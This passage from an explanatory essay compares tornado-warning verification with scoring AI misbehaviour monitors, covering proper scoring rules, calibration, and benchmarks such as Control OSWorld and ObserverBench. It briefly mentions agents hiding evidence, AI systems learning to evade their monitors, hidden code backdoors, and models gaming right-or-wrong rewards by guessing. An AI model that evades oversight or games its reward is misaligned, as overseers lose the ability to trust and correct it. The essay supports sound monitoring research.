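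A service can meet either the detection target or the false-alarm target by changing its threshold, but meeting both takes skill. In the model above, detecting 72% of tornadoes in advance without improving skill would produce a false-alarm ratio of about 77%. The official detection rate also includes credit for part of a tornado's path, which makes the target somewhat easier to meet but doesn't remove the conflict. An office in this position has to decide which target to miss. A developer who sets both kinds of target for a monitor creates the same conflict unless the monitor is skilful enough to meet them.

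Lead time has a different problem, because it mixes several quantities. Before October 2007 the service gave every tornado without an advance warning a lead time of zero and averaged over all tornadoes. The official figure was therefore the share of tornadoes warned of in advance, multiplied by the average lead time for those tornadoes. If that average had stayed at 18.8 minutes, the rise in the share from 26% in 1986 to 72% in 2003 would have lifted the official figure from about 5 minutes to 13. Warnings would have seemed to come much earlier, although only the share of tornadoes warned of in advance had changed.

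The current method divides each tornado into one-minute segments and averages their lead times. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a Texas tornado in December 2022 that lasted 16 minutes and got its first warning seven minutes after touchdown. The first seven of its 17 segments count as zero, and the other ten have lead times of 0 to 9 minutes, so the official lead time is 45/17, or 2.65 minutes. Anyone in its path at the start had no warning. The service's public definition still described lead time as the time between the warning and the tornado's arrival, and the mismatch made performance look 12% better.

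A monitor's average time to detection can mislead in the same ways. If missed cases are counted as a fixed delay, the average will mostly reflect how many cases were missed. If the developer leaves them out, missing the slow cases can improve the average. Reporting the detection rate separately from the delay for detected cases avoids both problems.

The averages also treat all tornadoes alike, whatever their strength. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) raise this objection from inside the service in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had met its lead-time target for the most destructive tornadoes since 2008. This did not show in the overall figure because 97% of tornadoes are weaker.

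None of the official targets measures deaths or losses prevented. When Bewley and colleagues recommended such measures, the service's parent agency replied that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and that most property damage would happen no matter how good the warning was. It proposed looking for measures of how well warnings inform people's decisions. Value, the third of Murphy's qualities, is still the hardest to score, even for tornadoes, whose damage is easy to see.

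### Squared error and CRPS as training losses

A target influences forecasters through their managers, but a training loss directly determines what a machine-learned weather model predicts. Squared error and CRPS are two possible losses, and they act differently when, for example, tomorrow has an 80% chance of staying dry and a 20% chance of 50 mm of rain.

A model trained on squared error to give a single number will learn to forecast the average, which is 10 mm. That forecast has an expected squared error of 400, against 500 for a forecast of 0 mm. But 10 mm certainly won't fall, and a city that closes a road at 25 mm would never close it on the basis of that forecast. On a map, the same averaging turns a storm that could take either of two tracks into weak rain along both.

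CRPS rewards the model for giving the whole distribution. Let P(*x*) be the forecast probability that the rainfall is at most *x*, and let O(*x*) be 1 if it turns out to be at most *x* and 0 if not. Then

CRPS = ∫ (P(*x*) − O(*x*))² d*x*.

This score adds up the Brier penalty for the event "at most *x*" over every possible *x*, so an honest distribution has the lowest expected score. The forecasts in the example compare as follows.

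| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 10 mm for certain | 16 |
| 0 mm for certain | 10 |
| 50% dry, 50% storm | 12.5 |
| 80% dry, 20% storm (honest) | 8 |

The model needs a way to express a distribution, for instance by producing many different forecasts. If it can give only one number, CRPS becomes the average absolute error, as the Japan Meteorological Agency notes. The best forecast here would then be 0 mm, which gives no sign of the storm.

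The guideline's sample scores illustrate the benefit of forecasting a distribution. For the height of a mid-level pressure surface in January 2009, the Japanese ensemble's CRPS was 25% lower than a single run's one day ahead, and 29% lower nine days ahead. Some of this improvement comes from averaging out the errors of individual runs rather than from expressing uncertainty.

Squared error doesn't cause this problem for a monitor that answers a yes-or-no question, because it is then the Brier score. The problem returns when a monitor has to predict an amount. A monitor trained on squared error to forecast the damage from an agent's actions would report $10,000 both for a certain loss of $10,000 and for a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A company might let the agent continue in the first case but stop it in the second.

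CRPS also has a weakness when developers apply it to each place separately, because it ignores how outcomes in different places are related. Suppose two towns each have a 20% chance of a flood. A model that gives each town 20% gets the same expected score whether it assumes the floods always happen together or never do. A rescue service with one crew needs to know whether both towns could flood at once. Likewise, a monitor can give honest probabilities for 100 transcripts from a new model without showing whether to expect a few scattered cases of misbehaviour or a small chance that all 100 are bad.

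### How far the weather resembles misbehaviour

Forecasters and monitor developers share the arithmetic of rare events, so the lessons about accuracy, skill scores and thresholds apply to monitors unchanged.

A bigger difference is that weather services can observe outcomes more easily. A rain gauge gives the same reading whatever the forecast was, and Wilks mentions about 12,000 rain forecasts in half a year of US data. At a base rate of 0.1%, 12,000 transcripts would contain about 12 cases of misbehaviour, and a company would have to pay reviewers to find them. Tornadoes are harder to record than rain but easier than misbehaviour. Finley admitted that some 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, and Murphy recounts an 1887 objection that observers might miss a tornado or confuse it with another kind of storm. But surveyors can find the damage from a strong tornado afterwards,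 while an agent may be trying to hide the evidence.

Weather services can also rely on a fairly stable climate, so decades of records give them a usable base rate for tomorrow's rain. But when a company replaces its AI model, the base rate of misbehaviour may change suddenly, and the new model may misbehave in ways that no earlier model did.

The weather does not react to forecasts. A tornado warning may send a town to its shelters, but it doesn't affect whether the tornado arrives, so the service can still score the warning. Scoring a monitor's report is harder when the report has stopped an agent. Forecasters can also study the same kinds of storm for a century, whereas an AI system that learns what its monitor looks for could change its behaviour to avoid detection.

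## How the chosen metric shapes the monitors that get built

Complaints about false alarms seem to have changed how US forecasters issued tornado warnings. Metrics affect monitors more mechanically, because developers use them to train and select monitors. Most developers take their metrics from papers in their field, and those papers rarely include a proper scoring rule.

### What researchers report

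Flores and colleagues used a language model to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, with a share above 50% at both. AUROC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. The Brier score's share was below 15% and the log score's was below 5%.

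Developers often train classifiers with a proper score, usually cross-entropy, but Flores and colleagues note that they often use a fixed-threshold measure to choose the final model. This can undo part of what the training achieved. Suppose an early version of a classifier is 80% confident in every verdict and gets 80 of 100 right. A later version is 99% confident in every verdict and gets 81 right. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the later version, even though its Brier score is 0.186 against 0.160 and its log score is 0.88 against 0.50 (lower is better for both).

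Papers on misbehaviour monitors mostly report ranking metrics and detection rates. *Control OSWorld* (2026), which tests monitors on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, reports AUROC, a partial AUROC for false-alarm rates up to 3%, and detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. *ObserverBench* (2026) reports AUROC and the number of hidden backdoors a monitor catches when auditors can read only the most suspicious 2% or 10% of code submissions. These measures suit a team with a fixed review budget.

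*Control OSWorld* also reports the average suspicion score on attacks and on honest runs. These averages do depend on the values of the scores, but a developer who looks for a wide gap between them will prefer a monitor that exaggerates. In the running example, the honest Monitor A averages 34% on bad transcripts and 0.8% on benign ones. Monitor B averages 72% and 5.6%, so its gap is twice as wide.

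Which cases count as misbehaviour also matters. *Control OSWorld* counts an attack only if the agent completes it, because a failed attempt might reflect the agent's weakness or a silent refusal. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a monitor gets no credit for catching an agent that tried and failed.

### Asking for a probability and grading a ranking

Some evaluations prompt monitors for probabilities but don't check those probabilities. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) bases its monitor prompt on one from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for detecting sabotage by agents. The prompt requests a suspicion score from 0 to 100, suggests treating it as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately, and defines 50 as having no idea whether the agent did anything suspicious. The suggestion and the definition are consistent only if the agent misbehaved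 in half the transcripts. At a base rate of 1.14%, a monitor with no evidence should report about 1, not 50.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, ask for well-calibrated scores, assuming that people can audit only 1% of transcripts. They then grade the monitors by AUROC and by the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. During development, they kept a prompt change only if it raised that detection rate on 200 malicious and 200 benign transcripts. A change that improved calibration without changing how the transcripts ranked would have failed this test.

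The word "calibration" has a narrower meaning in that paper. A "calibration failure" occurs when the monitor identifies the attack but gives it too low a score. Language-model annotators put 272 of 1,200 missed attacks in this category. Raising those scores would catch more attacks. But a monitor is also miscalibrated if it gives harmless transcripts too high a score, and this category doesn't include those errors.

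A written score can also leave out information the model has. In *ObserverBench*, a language model chose among ten possible scores. Using its probabilities for all ten raised AUROC from 0.786 to 0.830. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.979 with no prompt to judge the code.

### OpenAI's monitorability measure

Guan and colleagues needed a metric to compare how much different agents' outputs reveal to a monitor. The agents misbehave at different rates, so the metric must not depend on the base rate. This rules out accuracy and F1, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all bad transcripts. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 if half the transcripts are bad and 0.95 if 90% are.

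The chosen metric is the detection rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. If both rates are 99%, the monitor scores 0.98 at any base rate of misbehaviour.

The measure still has a built-in threshold. When the two rates are about equal, it rewards flagging anything riskier than the base rate, as Peirce's tornado measure does, regardless of what a review costs. Suppose a program raises a flag for every report of 50% or more. Monitor A then flags only the high group and scores 0.53 × 0.996 = 0.52. Monitor B, which exaggerates, also flags the middle group and scores higher, at 0.92 × 0.91 = 0.84. A would get the same 0.84 if the developer lowered its threshold to 5%.

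This does little harm when researchers hold the monitor fixed and compare agents, as Guan and colleagues mostly do, but it would be a problem for a developer who used the product to choose between monitors with a fixed threshold.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models keep making confident false statements partly because most evaluations give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten influential evaluations examined in the paper, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

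Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. If one responds "I don't know" to the remaining 30 questions, it scores 70. If the other guesses, it averages 73 correct answers and 27 false ones. A developer who selects the model with the higher average score would choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. One possible change is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average.

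When a monitor must answer yes or no, as in AutoMonitor-Bench, scoring it on accuracy rewards guessing "benign" if misbehaviour is rare. Scoring tornado forecasts on accuracy likewise favoured never forecasting a tornado, because tornadoes are rare.

### Adding a proper score to the reward

Reinforcement learning usually rewards language models in the same right-or-wrong way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier term to this reward and trains in four steps:

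1. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence *q*.
2. A program checks the answer and sets *y* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The model receives a reward of *y* − (*q* − *y*)².
4. Training compares several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The table applies this rule to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

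| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 in every row, so training would not push the monitor towards any particular stated confidence.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score instead. As shown earlier, a log term can let an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earn a higher reward than an answer that might be right. The method avoids this by generating the answer first and training only the confidence that follows. It also clips the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, so the penalty stays finite.

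Some models don't state a confidence but do assign a probability to each possible answer. Suppose a monitor says "bad" with probability *p* about a transcript that has a 30% chance of being bad. If it earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is highest at *p* = 0. *SanSi* (2026) trains a model to choose among listed options and subtracts from this reward the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. Saying "bad" then earns 0.3 − *p* on average and saying "benign" earns *p* − 0.3, so training raises *p* when it is below 0.3 and lowers it when it is above. The paper shows that this reward moves the model in the same direction as the Brier score. In three training runs, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 under a supervised loss, with similar accuracy.

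### Effects on accuracy and calibration

Two papers continue this work. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Brier reward on factual questions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains agents to predict at each step whether they will complete their task. The table compares the main results. For *Beyond Binary Rewards*, "before" means training with the right-or-wrong reward.

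| Paper | Proper score | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Brier | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Log | 0.35 | 0.02 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Brier | 0.38 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Hathidara | Brier, with extra terms | 0.42 | below 0.12 | task success | not reduced |

Calibration improved greatly in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy. Discrimination can also improve. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' main test, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

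The gains are less dependable on unfamiliar questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the average ECE on six other sets of questions was 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward. Training with the Brier term lowered it to 0.21, which is still large. The ECE of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical questions but stayed near 0.29 on common-sense questions.

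Prompting alone improved calibration much less. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* prompted the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. This is a reason to doubt that asking a monitor for probabilities in its prompt will make it calibrated.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker whenever it felt unsure of its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is *p*, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5*p* exceeds 7*p* − 2, that is, when *p* is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%. This reward fixes the threshold during training. If the model reported a confidence instead, each user could choose their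 own threshold.

Adding terms to a reward can make the best-scoring report differ from what the model believes. To stop confidences collapsing to 0% or 100%, one of Hathidara's rewards adds 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*) to the Brier reward, where *c* is the stated confidence. If the model believes the chance of success is *p*, its best report is then (*p* + 0.2)/1.4 instead of *p*, so it should report 18% when it believes the chance is 5%. A misbehaviour monitor trained with this reward would do best by reporting 14% for a transcript with a 0.1% risk, so nearly all its reports would be far too high.

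Hathidara also compared six forms of confidence reward on an online-shopping task. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, and the differences were within the margin of error. The linear score, which is improper, reached 0.84. Hathidara reported only AUROC for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the linear score pushed confidences towards 0% and 100%, as the theory predicts.

A confidence score can also predict success just by tracking superficial features, such as output length. In Hathidara's three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for the trained confidences. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that only counts steps. A developer should test a monitor against an equally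 simple baseline, such as transcript length.

### Models that judge another model's work

Nearly all these experiments train a model to judge its own answers. A misbehaviour monitor judges another model's, which should make a proper reward safer to use. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends proper scores for training probes and other confidence estimators while the agent stays fixed, but not as the sole reward for the agent. An agent trained that way might choose failures because they are easy to predict. A monitor that reads finished transcripts can't do this, because it can't change what happened in them.

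The closest test is in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which trained separate classifiers to read another model's solution and estimate the chance that it was right. The classifiers learned from labelled examples rather than through reinforcement learning.

| Judge | ECE on familiar questions | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, log score | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Separate classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 |
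| Linear probe, log score | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The model itself, Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The separate classifiers did relatively better on mathematics, where they matched the self-judging model's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). But every judge became much less calibrated when the questions changed. Developers of misbehaviour monitors should expect the same problem, since they train monitors mostly on staged cases and use them on real ones.

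These classifiers judged whether answers were right, which a program can check. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning with a proper score to train a misbehaviour monitor, so we don't yet know how far the gains would carry over.

### How leaderboards reward extreme reports

Keeping only the monitor with the best score rewards extreme probability reports, even under a proper scoring rule, as Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007. When misbehaviour is rare, the more extreme report is usually the one closer to zero.

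Suppose two monitors differ only on ten transcripts, each of which has an independent 5% chance of being bad. One monitor reports 5% for each, and the other reports 0%.

| Bad transcripts among the ten | Chance | Honest monitor's total Brier penalty | Rival's total Brier penalty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.025 | 0 | Rival |
| One | 32% | 0.925 | 1 | Honest |
| Two or more | 9% | 1.825 or more | 2 or more | Honest |

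The honest monitor has the lower expected penalty, 0.475 against 0.5, but the rival wins 60% of the time. More competitors make the incentive to misreport stronger. If 49 honest monitors with the same beliefs entered, they would all tie, and each would have less than a 1% chance of winning, while the rival's chance would still be 60%.

A developer who uses a small test set to pick the best of many prompts can therefore easily choose one that rounds small risks down to zero. A larger test set largely solves the problem in this example. With 200 such transcripts instead of ten, the monitor that reports 0% would win only about 3% of the time.

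Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a contest that keeps honesty optimal when outcomes are independent. It holds a lottery for each event, and whoever wins the most lotteries wins the contest. With two monitors, the first monitor's chance of winning a lottery is

½ + ½ × (second monitor's Brier penalty − first monitor's Brier penalty).

A monitor has the best chance of winning each lottery if it reports honestly, and winning an extra lottery never hurts it. For example, when a transcript has a 5% risk and the rival reports honestly, the monitor has a 50% chance of winning if it reports 5% and a 49.9% chance if it reports 0%.

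The drawback is that luck plays a much larger part. On 10,000 transcripts, Monitor A would beat B about 98% of the time, but it would beat C, which always reports the base rate, only about 64% of the time. With ordinary Brier totals, A would almost certainly beat either one. A developer who controls the test set would do better to retest the leading monitors on many new transcripts.

### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

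The best evidence on finished products comes from guard models, classifiers that label a user's request or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. They detect harmful content rather than misbehaviour by an agent, but developers build them in much the same way as some monitors.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from each model's confidence in its verdicts. The lowest average ECE of any model was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified.

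Monitors can also be underconfident. On jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. The other 21 or more must come from underconfident verdicts.

Liu and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining. Temperature scaling, which uses labelled data to make all the probabilities more or less extreme, worked better for responses. Contextual calibration worked better for requests. It measures the model's bias towards one label on an input without content, then corrects for that bias, and needs no labelled data.

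Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models, including a new one of their own. A version of Qwen3Guard was best at ranking, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% against 92.7% for the new model. But the new model had a lower expected calibration error (0.088 against 0.138) and better Brier and log scores. A developer who chose by ranking alone would have picked the model with the less reliable probabilities.

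That doesn't show that choosing models by rankings made guard models worse calibrated. The new model also has a different design. It compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", while most guard models predict the label directly. Developers usually train those models with a proper score, so the training metric probably doesn't fully explain their calibration errors. Differences between the training data and the benchmarks could produce the same errors.

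For a cleaner test, a developer could take many saved versions of one monitor, select one by AUROC and another by Brier score, and compare their calibration on fresh transcripts. If the two were equally well calibrated, selecting by AUROC probably did not cause that monitor's calibration errors.
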